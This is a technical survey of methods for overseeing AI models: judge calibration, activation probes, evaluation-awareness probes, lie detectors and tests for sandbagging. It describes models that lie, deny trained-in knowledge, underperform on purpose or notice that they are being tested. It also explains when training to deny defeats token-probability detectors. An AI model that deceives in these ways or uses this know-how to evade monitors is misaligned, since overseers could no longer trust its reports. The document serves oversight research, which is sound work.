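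*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted a slope and an intercept to P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of math questions. The slopes were nearly the same (0.53, 0.57 and 0.54), but the intercepts were 0.48, −1.74 and 0.43. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.84 with the first set's values and 0.38 with the second's. The model's overconfidence seems fairly stable, but the intercept also depends on how many of the answers in each set are correct. An overseer who keeps the old intercept when moving to harder questions could badly misjudge how likely an answer is to be correct.

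Reusing a slope from earlier work is also risky. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) did this with a fixed slope of √3 to make cautious forecasts more extreme. Their squared error rose by 1.7%, and the inconsistency between forecasts for a question and its negation rose by 61%.

Even a well-fitted line corrects all items with the same score in the same way. If a judge is overconfident about code and underconfident about prose, a single fit will be wrong for both. An overseer with enough labels can fit each group separately. More flexible curves can also be used, but *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that some of them memorized the labelled examples when the judge's scores took only a few distinct values. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, was the most robust choice.

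### Why a shift doesn't improve the ranking

Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.85 and a correct one scores 0.75. If the overseer subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds of each, the scores become 0.59 and 0.43. The correct answer now falls below the threshold of 0.5, and the wrong answer still ranks higher. Shifting all the log-odds by the same amount preserves the ranking, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope, so neither can change AUROC.

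Applying the same shift to every score helps an overseer who uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5, or who needs the scores to be probabilities. It doesn't change which answers are flagged if the overseer picks the threshold from labelled data, for example to allow 1% false alarms, because the threshold moves with the scores. A correction can change the ranking only if it differs between items. Reversing the question can do this because it adds a second reading of each item. Using separate shifts for groups of items scored with different prompts can also do it.

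Fewer of these repairs work on written answers. A bare "Yes" could come from a judge at 0.51 or 0.99, so the overseer can't tell which verdicts a shift would reverse. Asking the reverse question still exposes contradictions, but each contradiction leaves a tie. The overseer can rescale stated confidences, but answers with the same confidence stay tied, and a stated 100 has infinite log-odds unless the overseer caps it. The pass-rate formula still works because it needs only verdicts and labels.

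### Limiting a bias instead of removing it

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, don't try to work out what an unbiased score would be. They limit how far a measured bias can move the scores. They first change answers in a way that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting them, and calculate the root-mean-square change in the judge's scores, Δ. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result guarantees that another change of the same kind moves the scores by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ, provided that

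$$\Delta \sqrt{2/\delta} < \tau$$

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below 0.035. If the judge's measured Δ is 0.35, the overseer has to shrink the scores to less than a tenth of their original spread. In tests with four judges on 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The shrinking provides the protection, since the theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise and the guarantee also holds with any smaller amount. Shrinking reduces real differences between answers along with the bias, so the correlation matters as much as the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the batch of answers that the overseer tested, and only the kinds of change that the overseer measured or others with no larger effect. Testing a judge with reformatted answers doesn't reveal leniency, for example, because a judge that gave every answer full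 marks would have a Δ of zero and would meet the bound without any shrinking.

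## Do a judge's activations hold more than its yes/no probability?

A judge's yes/no probability records only the last step of a long computation. Just before the verdict, every layer of the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, its *activations*. The model turns the final list, **h**, into logits by combining it with a fixed list of weights **u** for each token. If each verdict has only one spelling, the log-odds are

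$$\ell = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{No}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The yes/no probability measures the final activations along only one direction. Training optimized that direction for predicting the next word, which isn't quite the same task as ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

Fitting a probe means searching for a better direction. The simplest kind computes σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), with **w** and *b* fitted so that correct answers score high and wrong ones low. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, (2, 0) for a correct answer and (2, −3) for a wrong one. If the verdict's log-odds equal the first number, both answers get a probability of 0.88. A probe can separate them by using the second number.

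### Training a probe at the verdict position

Gulati and Wunder compared the two readings on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judged its own answers. Both readings came from the same judging prompt, at the position just before the model writes its verdict.

For the probe, Gulati and Wunder recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. They ranked the heads by how well each one separated correct from wrong answers in the training data, kept the best 32, and trained a small neural network on their outputs. The final score averages five such networks with different random starting points. These settings were the same for every model and dataset.

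Unlike the yes/no probability, the probe needs a label for each training answer, here whether the answer matched the reference solution. There were about 7,000 labels per model and dataset, but wrong answers were often scarce. Qwen2.5 7B got only 5% of its GSM8K training problems wrong, which left about 370 errors to learn from.

### Finding errors with a small review budget

Each score flagged the 5% of test answers it rated lowest. When more than 5% of answers are wrong, even a perfect score can't flag them all, so the table includes the highest possible recall.

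| Model | Dataset | Wrong answers | Highest possible recall | Recall, yes/no probability | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

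The probe found more errors than the yes/no probability in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4). The gains on MATH were small partly because of the limit on recall. For Llama on MATH, nearly every answer the probe flagged was wrong, compared with about 79% of those flagged by the yes/no probability. The largest gain was for Gemma on GSM8K, where 45 of the 66 answers with the lowest yes/no probabilities were correct.

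The results were less uniform at larger budgets. On MATH, the probe stayed ahead at every budget that Gulati and Wunder report. On GSM8K, its lead grew for Llama but shrank for Gemma and Qwen, and was no longer clear for either when 20% of answers were reviewed. For Qwen, the yes/no probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe. By the AUROC identity given earlier, this corresponds to an average recall over all budgets of 84.3%, against 82.9% for the probe. Since the probe was ahead at 5%, it must have been behind at some larger budgets.

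### How many errors remain

Recall measures the errors that reviewers catch, but users see the errors that reviewers miss. If π is the proportion of wrong answers, *R* the recall and *b* the share of answers reviewed, the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

$$\text{residual risk} = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers can check 50. At 20% recall, they catch 20 errors and leave 80 among the 950 unreviewed answers (8.4%). At 30% recall, they leave 70 (7.4%). The ten extra points of recall lower the residual risk by one point.

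The same gain in recall lowers residual risk more when errors are common. The probe's 22.5-point gain in recall for Gemma on GSM8K lowered residual risk by 1.4 points, while its 10.7-point gain for Llama lowered it by 2.0. The identity also means that, on the same answers and budget, better recall implies lower residual risk, so a developer who reports both has provided only one piece of evidence.

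### Deciding which problems to solve again

An overseer can also use more computing time on doubtful answers instead of human time. Gulati and Wunder had the model attempt the lowest-scoring 10% of GSM8K problems five more times each and took the majority answer. This raised the average number of solving calls per problem from 1 to 1.5.

For Llama, choosing problems with the probe gave an accuracy 2.2 points higher than choosing them at random, and 1.2 points higher than choosing them with the yes/no probability. For Gemma, the probe beat random choice by 0.9 points but tied with the yes/no probability.

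The ideal score here would predict whether a retry will help, rather than only whether the first answer is wrong, because a model may get the same problem wrong again and a retry can also do harm. When Llama retried all 1,308 problems, the majority vote fixed 120 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong. Neither the probe nor the yes/no probability was trained to predict whether a retry will help.

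### Is it the activations or the labels?

The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the yes/no probability used no labels, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the labels. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on output signals with the same labels.

Wang (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Confidently Wrong*, using questions about company filings. The output signals were the model's P(True) and three scores based on the log-probabilities of its answer. The probe read activations averaged over the answer as the model wrote it, not activations from a later verdict. For Qwen3 8B on the FinQA dataset, reviewing 20% of answers caught 45% of errors with the probe, 38% with a trained combination of the output signals and 37% with P(True) alone. Because the combination was also trained on labels, labels alone don't explain the probe's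 advantage on FinQA. On a second dataset, TAT-QA, the probe and the combination had similar AUROCs for all three models tested.

A probe can also succeed by picking up superficial features of the text. When Wang trained one on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, which can't understand text, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.625. Gains over 0.5 therefore overstate how much a probe relies on the model's understanding.

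The largest published gap shows the same problem. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, were right 45.6% of the time, and probes on the same judges were right 84.6%. But a classifier given only the lengths of the responses reached 80%. Removing the linear influence of length and eight other surface features lowered the probes' accuracy to 68.6%. That is still well above the 50.7% with shuffled labels, so the activations did contain some real information about quality.

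The verdicts in this study were also forced reads, which may have put the judges at a disadvantage. One judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, gave a verdict in the requested format in only 0.3% of its replies before fine-tuning.

Across eight benchmarks, the probes helped most where response length alone predicted the human preference. On JudgeBench, where it didn't, they were about as accurate as the order-averaged verdicts. The probes gave no consistent advantage when judges rated one response at a time. An overseer can check in advance whether a probe is likely to help by training a classifier on length alone. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that a probe is worth using when that classifier is more than roughly 75% accurate.

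### Moving the probe to another dataset

Gulati and Wunder also trained probes on one math dataset and tested them on the other. The table shows AUROCs. The last column gives results for a classifier that uses only seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits.

| Model | Tested on | Yes/no probability | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset | Surface features, other dataset |
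|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

Every probe lost accuracy when transferred to a new dataset, by 0.040 to 0.270, and the yes/no probability beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. For Llama on MATH, the probe went from far better than the yes/no probability to clearly worse, and even the surface features beat it. Weight precision and the answer length limit also differed between the datasets, so the new problems may not account for the whole loss. Real deployments also change in several ways at once, however, so the loss still matters for oversight. Without fresh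 labels from the new setting, the yes/no probability is the safer choice.

Probes that detect a judge's biases may transfer better to new benchmarks than probes for correctness. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, probes that predicted position flips on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that directions associated with scoring bias predicted judge failures on three unseen benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.82. This may be because a preference for the first response produces similar activations whatever the topic, while the signs of a mistake probably depend more on the task.

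### Probes for judges that reason

Probes have a clearer role when the judge reasons first, because the verdict token then mostly repeats a conclusion the judge has already written. *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes a linear probe for this case, which estimates the chance that the verdict is right from the last token's activations at a layer near the middle of the model. The researchers trained it to minimize squared error on 4,000 labelled comparisons, half with a checkable answer and half with a human preference.

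They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with two methods that sample ten verdicts. *Consistency* uses the share of samples that favor a response, and *majority* takes the most common verdict and uses its share of the votes. These are the calibration errors for Qwen3 32B:

| Test set | Stated confidence | Consistency | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
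| Human preferences | 0.194 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (not in training) | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (not in training) | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe had the lowest error on checkable answers and on JudgeBench for all six standard judges in the study. It needs only one reply from the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as the sampling methods.

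The exception is RewardBench, where the probe's scores were too low because the judges were right more often than in training. Qwen3 32B got 94% of the RewardBench pairs right, compared with 67% of the human preferences. The researchers call the low scores conservative and suggest that this suits high-stakes uses. The scores may be low partly for a simpler reason, which is that the probe learned the typical accuracy in its training data and stays close to it.

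The ranking results fit that explanation. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.712 for Qwen3 32B, barely above the 0.692 of stated confidence. It was 0.581 for Llama 70B and 0.524 for Llama 8B, the latter close to guessing. The probability of the written tokens had an AUROC near 0.5 for all three of these judges.

The prompt also told the judges to express any uncertainty in their reasoning, so the probe may be detecting hedges that an overseer could find in the text.

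### Truth or belief?

Because correctness and the judge's belief usually agree, a probe trained on correctness labels may track either one. The two kinds of probe give different scores only in the middle rows of this table:

| The answer is | The judge believes it is | Probe that tracks truth | Probe that tracks belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | high | high |
| correct | wrong | high | low |
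| wrong | correct | low | high |
| wrong | wrong | low | low |

We can't tell which kind a probe is from the fact that it beats the yes/no probability, because the verdict token may be a noisy expression of the judge's belief, and the probe could be reading that same belief with less noise. The difference matters most in the third row, because a probe that tracks belief will miss the errors that have fooled the judge.

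*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested probes on the two middle rows. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered math problems and questions about film actors, then judged their own answers. Lu kept only confident judgments, with a yes/no probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, so fitting it did not use the models' judgments.

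Lu trained each probe on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this backwards ordering. Lu also tried to separate correctness from self-judgment by fitting a direction to each. The self-judgment direction carried over to the other subject every time. The correctness direction ranked cases where the two conflicted backwards, even in most tests within the same subject.

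This is a strong reason not to treat a probe's success on new data as proof that it detects truth, but it doesn't establish that every correctness probe tracks belief. Lu's probes were simple averages, read before the judging prompt, while Gulati and Wunder trained a neural network on activations from the judging prompt. Nobody has yet tested their probe on cases where belief and truth conflict, so it could be tracking either one.

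Wang's results offer some hope that activations can expose confident errors. On FinQA, among answers that the model repeated in all eight new attempts, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output signal. However, repeating an answer isn't the same as judging it correct, and the probe lost accuracy when Wang moved it to another dataset.

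### Awareness of being tested

Activations can also differ from what a model writes about its own situation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether six open models could tell tests from ordinary use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether their wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real conversations from prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

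The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 rated their replies to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing behavior because of the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's replies got a 0. The probe's score was only weakly correlated with these ratings, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model. For four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well.

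An overseer shouldn't take a model's silence as evidence that it hasn't noticed a test. The weak correlation is harder to interpret, because all the prompts in that comparison were test prompts and nearly all the ratings were zero, which left little variation for any probe to predict. Heidari and colleagues also didn't ask the models directly whether they were being tested, so the study doesn't compare the probe with a stated answer to that question. The probe's direction seems to influence what models write. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluation side in four models, which raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of them and gave irregular results in the fourth.

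Token probabilities can reveal some of this unspoken awareness without a probe. In *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness*, Aranguri (2026) measured how likely Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. The highest probability in a single reply separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for counting how often the model voiced suspicion across 100 replies per prompt.

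The probability was almost the same whether or not a particular reply mentioned a test. It depended more on whether the prompt ever led the model to mention one. Part of the mismatch between activations and text may therefore be chance, since a single reply is only one sample of what the model might have written. Aranguri didn't compare the method directly with a probe, and the method works only if the model has some tendency to state its suspicion.

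## Does a model that lies give itself away in its token probabilities?

When asked whether it lied, a model that did might write "No" but assign more probability to "Yes" than an honest model would. An overseer who can read log-probabilities could then catch the lie without a confession.

The idea is plausible because the probability of each token depends on the whole conversation, including any evidence that the model lied. A prompt that says to deny everything may make "No" the likelier word without removing the pull of the true answer. Suppose two models both answer "No" to "Did you lie in your last message?", with these invented yes/no probabilities:

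| | Before training to deny | After training to deny |
|---|---|---|
| Model that lied | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Honest model | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Before the training, a threshold of 0.05 separates the two models, even though their written answers are identical.

The reply to this argument is that training a model to deny something acts directly on these probabilities. If *p* is the probability of "Yes" and ℓ its log-odds, the usual training loss for the answer "No" is −ln(1 − *p*), and its slope is

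$$\frac{d}{d\ell}\bigl[-\ln(1-p)\bigr] = p$$

Each training example therefore pushes the log-odds of "Yes" down in proportion to *p*, so larger leaks shrink faster. The push is eight times as strong at 0.08 as at 0.01. Once *p* is 0.01 for both models, no threshold, rescaling or extra decimal place can distinguish them on this question.

The overseer then needs evidence the training didn't affect. That could be the model's answer to a different question, its written reasoning, its activations, or its behavior on a task where the hidden fact matters. The reply also doesn't apply if nobody trained the model to deny anything, for example if it lied because a prompt told it to. A detector that catches prompted lies may therefore fail on trained ones.

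### Why the overseer needs honest control questions

A probability of 0.08 on "Yes" isn't evidence of a lie until the overseer knows what the same model does when it has nothing to hide. A *control question* has the same form as the real question but asks about something on which the overseer expects an honest answer. Here are two more invented models, both of which deny knowing anything about the user:

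| | "Do you know my gender?" | "Do you know my age?" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's gender and hides it | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Hides nothing but leans towards "yes" | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The log-odds of the two answers differ by 2.2 for the first model and by 0 for the second. Subtracting the control removes a constant bias towards "yes", so only the first model looks suspicious.

Such leans can be strong enough to produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes/no questions about goals and training to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four. It said "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective but "no" to a secret one. On questions about four hidden behaviors that nobody had trained into it, it falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

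### Asking about something else

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, proposed a detector that never asks about the lie. After a suspicious reply, the overseer asks a fixed list of unrelated yes/no questions and checks whether the pattern of answers resembles the pattern that follows known lies. For question *k*, the detector records the difference between the two log-probabilities, and a trained classifier adds up the differences:

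$$d_k = \ln p_k(\text{yes}) - \ln p_k(\text{no}), \qquad P(\text{lie}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Bigr)$$

Many small shifts can add up. Suppose there are 50 questions, each with a weight of 0.5, and lying shifts every *d*<sub>k</sub> by 0.1. No single answer changes noticeably, but the total shift is 2.5, which is enough to raise the estimated chance of a lie from 0.22 to 0.78.

This method may avoid the objection about training, because teaching a model to deny a lie doesn't directly train its answers to unrelated questions. But different kinds of lie may not produce the same pattern. Cooney and colleagues report that the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal, and that the original work found no effective way to set the classifier's threshold.

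### Lies that a prompt asks for

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the broadest test of this detector, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, through direct instructions, pressure or role-play. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer under a lying prompt was probably not a mistake.

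They compared four detectors:

| Detector | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions, with no reasoning allowed |
| Follow-up probe | Activations at the model's yes/no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" |
| Statement probe | Activations averaged over the suspicious reply itself |
| Reasoning judge | The text of the reply and of the reasoning before it |

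The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, didn't see the system prompt and rated its confidence that a reply was a lie from 0 to 10. Ratings of 8 or more counted as lies. The other three detectors were trained separately for each model, with thresholds that flagged about 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The unrelated-question classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94, depending on the model. Balanced accuracy weights lies and honest replies equally, so guessing gives 0.5. Replacing the classifier's log-probabilities with activations from the same answers lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.76, so deeper access to the model didn't help this method.

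Log-probabilities were especially useful on models that don't reason before answering. On Llama 3.3 70B, the judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, while the unrelated-question classifier reached 0.84. The judge could often detect false answers, but the text contained little evidence of whether they were lies or mistakes. But the classifier needs immediate yes/no answers, so Cooney and colleagues couldn't train it for models such as gpt-oss, whose reasoning can't be switched off.

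### Lies that training instils

To study lies that are trained into a model, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some believe the user is male, or believe the user is female, but deny knowing the user's gender. Some deliberately do badly on math questions in English, and others have hidden habits such as inventing citations. The researchers collected replies written under a system prompt that described the behavior, had GPT-5.5 lightly edit them, and trained the model on the edited replies without the prompt.

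The organisms state the hidden fact in their reasoning and then deny it in their answer. To check that the belief was more than a memorized line, the researchers set tasks that use it indirectly. In one task, the organisms had to produce a French translation in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one.

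The table compares median results for prompted and trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Statement probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The reasoning judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning. A model that kept the belief out of its reasoning would be much harder for this judge to catch.

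The unrelated-question classifier's fall from 0.85 to 0.50 doesn't establish that training removes the leak. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender prompts, the classifier's balanced accuracy was only 0.51, so it seems to fail on this kind of secret whether or not anyone has trained the model to keep it. The follow-up probe provides better evidence. It reached 0.85 on the same prompted secrets, so its decline on the trained ones probably does come from the training.

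The size of each fall is also uncertain. The paper describes the prompted figures as coming from the same two Qwen models, but in its model-by-model results, the unrelated-question classifier scores 0.76 and 0.80 on those models, and the follow-up probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. By those numbers, the classifier's score fell less than the table suggests, and the probe's fell more.

The threshold also causes part of the failure. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but one has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the other, the statement probe, is barely above guessing. The statement probe still ranks lies above honest replies fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary requests doesn't fall between their scores. An overseer with honest control questions from the same setting could choose a better threshold. This would help the unrelated-question classifier less, because with an AUROC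 of 0.62 it separates lies from honest replies poorly at any threshold.

None of the four detectors uses the simplest signal, the probability the model assigns to "yes" when the overseer asks it directly about the lie. The study therefore doesn't measure how much that probability still reveals after training.

### Models trained to censor

Some developers have already released models that they trained to say false things. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, ten ordinary answers per question revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After the model was fine-tuned on general honesty data that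 didn't cover these subjects, ten answers revealed 73%.

The researchers tested two ways of asking the models about their own false answers. In one, they presented the answer as if another model had written it and asked the model to assess it. In the other, they continued the conversation and asked, "Did you make any factually inaccurate or biased statements in your last response?" Both methods use the model's written reply, not its log-probabilities.

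Presenting the answer as another model's work was nearly as accurate as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored in this way. The direct question worked on the larger Qwen3 model, though with more false alarms. It failed on the smaller one, which confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

A likely explanation is that the censorship training changed what the models say about these subjects but not how they assess someone else's claims. This is encouraging for oversight, since a model can judge its own false statement soundly if the question doesn't present it as the model's own. But a developer could prevent this by also training the model to approve such statements. The researchers also left out replies for which their measures of honesty conflicted, which probably made the task easier.

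### Training a model to admit its lies

Training can also make a model's answer to "Did you lie?" more truthful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, deliberately poor performance, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and misleading explanations of how the model reached an answer.

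They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, A for yes or B for no. The AUROC was presumably computed from the probability of that letter, which would make this a logit readout. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting alone. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and more varied training data didn't improve transfer to the other kinds of lie.

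Training carried over between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Some of the training labels may have been impossible to learn. A model that picks an answer because of a hint and then invents a justification may have no access to the real cause, in which case it can't learn to report it.

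Without fine-tuning, the much larger Qwen3 235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models of all sizes did better when the prompt asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a third-person question lets the model step out of a role it is playing. But the basic third-person prompt also let the model write an explanation and a score from 1 to 100, while the basic direct prompt allowed only one letter. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning or the finer scale.

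All of these results depend on uncertain labels. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it checked them, often because it was unclear whether the model was lying or confused.

### Does a lie look uncertain?

An overseer could also look for doubt about the answer itself instead of asking about lying. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compared written and token-based measures of doubt on the same replies. The scenarios, such as a salesperson promoting counterfeit goods, put the models under pressure to deceive but didn't instruct them to say anything false. GPT-5-Nano read each model's reasoning and marked the deceptive replies.

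The researchers asked each model to state, in the same reply as its answer, how likely the answer was to be factually correct. They later showed the model its answer in a new conversation and read P(True). They also averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the original reply. The table gives the AUROC for detecting deception from a low value of each measure.

| Measure | Qwen3 32B, DeceptionBench | Qwen3 32B, MASK | GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK |
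|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of being correct | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

The stated number was the best signal in every column, although P(True) nearly matched it in one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models stated their confidence with the scenario and their own reasoning in context, while P(True) came from a fresh conversation. For gpt-oss-20b on DeceptionBench, average token probability did better than stated belief (0.754 against 0.600), but that result is based on about 30 deceptive replies.

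Instructions to give a false answer didn't move average token probability in a consistent direction across models. On a separate set of ethical dilemmas, they raised it by 0.017 to 0.038 for Qwen3, but lowered it by 0.016 to 0.029 for GLM and by 0.047 to 0.068 for gpt-oss. An overseer who learned from gpt-oss that lies lower the average would expect the opposite of what happens in Qwen3. This is less surprising given that the average covers every word of the reply, so it reflects how predictable the wording is more than whether the claim is true.

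The low stated numbers don't show that a model would report low confidence when trying to deceive an overseer. The prompts behind the table asked for correct answers. Three other prompts in the study asked for false ones, and one of those also asked for the highest confidence the model could justify. None of the prompts told the models to misreport whether an answer was true, and the models mostly reported this honestly. When Qwen3 was told to give false answers to the dilemmas with maximum certainty, its stated averages were 0.85 for the confidence it could defend and 0.05 for the chance that the answer was correct.

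Training can make a model's lies harder to detect from its token probabilities. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp or a woman's name. One version of Qwen2.5 72B gave an average stated chance of being correct of 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones. Neither this stated chance nor the average token probability could separate false answers from correct ones. In the five other cases that met the study's criteria, token probability still separated them, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98, and often did so better than the stated chance.

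So training can erase the difference, but doesn't always. It's also doubtful that these false answers are lies. The models usually reasoned as if the false answer were correct, and GPT-5-Nano marked no more than a quarter of them as deceptive.

Even a lie detector that works may be measuring probability rather than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. To separate truth from probability, they showed models a series of examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one. They ran this test and two others on eight published probes, and every probe failed at least one. Token probabilities have the same problem more directly, since a wrong answer that the context makes likely will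 look confident by definition.

### When the model hides an answer confidently

A model may also hide knowledge by answering test questions wrong to appear less capable than it is. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one.

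The model version uses multiple-choice questions. On questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes the average difference between its activations for the right option and for the wrong ones. On a new question, each option *j* gets a score *r*<sub>j</sub> for how closely its activations match that direction. If ŷ is the option the model chooses, the detector computes

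$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

Suppose the scores for options A to D are 0.1, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.0, and *D* is the highest score minus the score of the option the model chooses. If the model answers B, *D* is 0. If it answers A, *D* is 1.3, which suggests that it recognizes B as correct and is hiding this. A model that doesn't know the answer should give all four options similar scores, so *D* should be small whichever one it chooses.

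Across eight models told to answer wrongly, the highest-scoring option was correct 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they didn't know the answer to. For comparison, Dingeto trained detectors on the model's outputs. The next table shows how well each kind of detector distinguished answers a model was hiding from answers it didn't know, in models that other researchers had trained or modified.

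| Model | Outputs, AUROC | Activations, AUROC | Both, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers well only when given a password | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Modified to block dangerous answers | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

The outputs did well here because both models tended to give their wrong answers with low confidence. If a model knows that the answer is B and writes A, its option probabilities might be 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, and an overseer can see the low confidence. But if the model puts 0.97 on A, the distribution has the same shape as that of an honest model that is sure of its answer.

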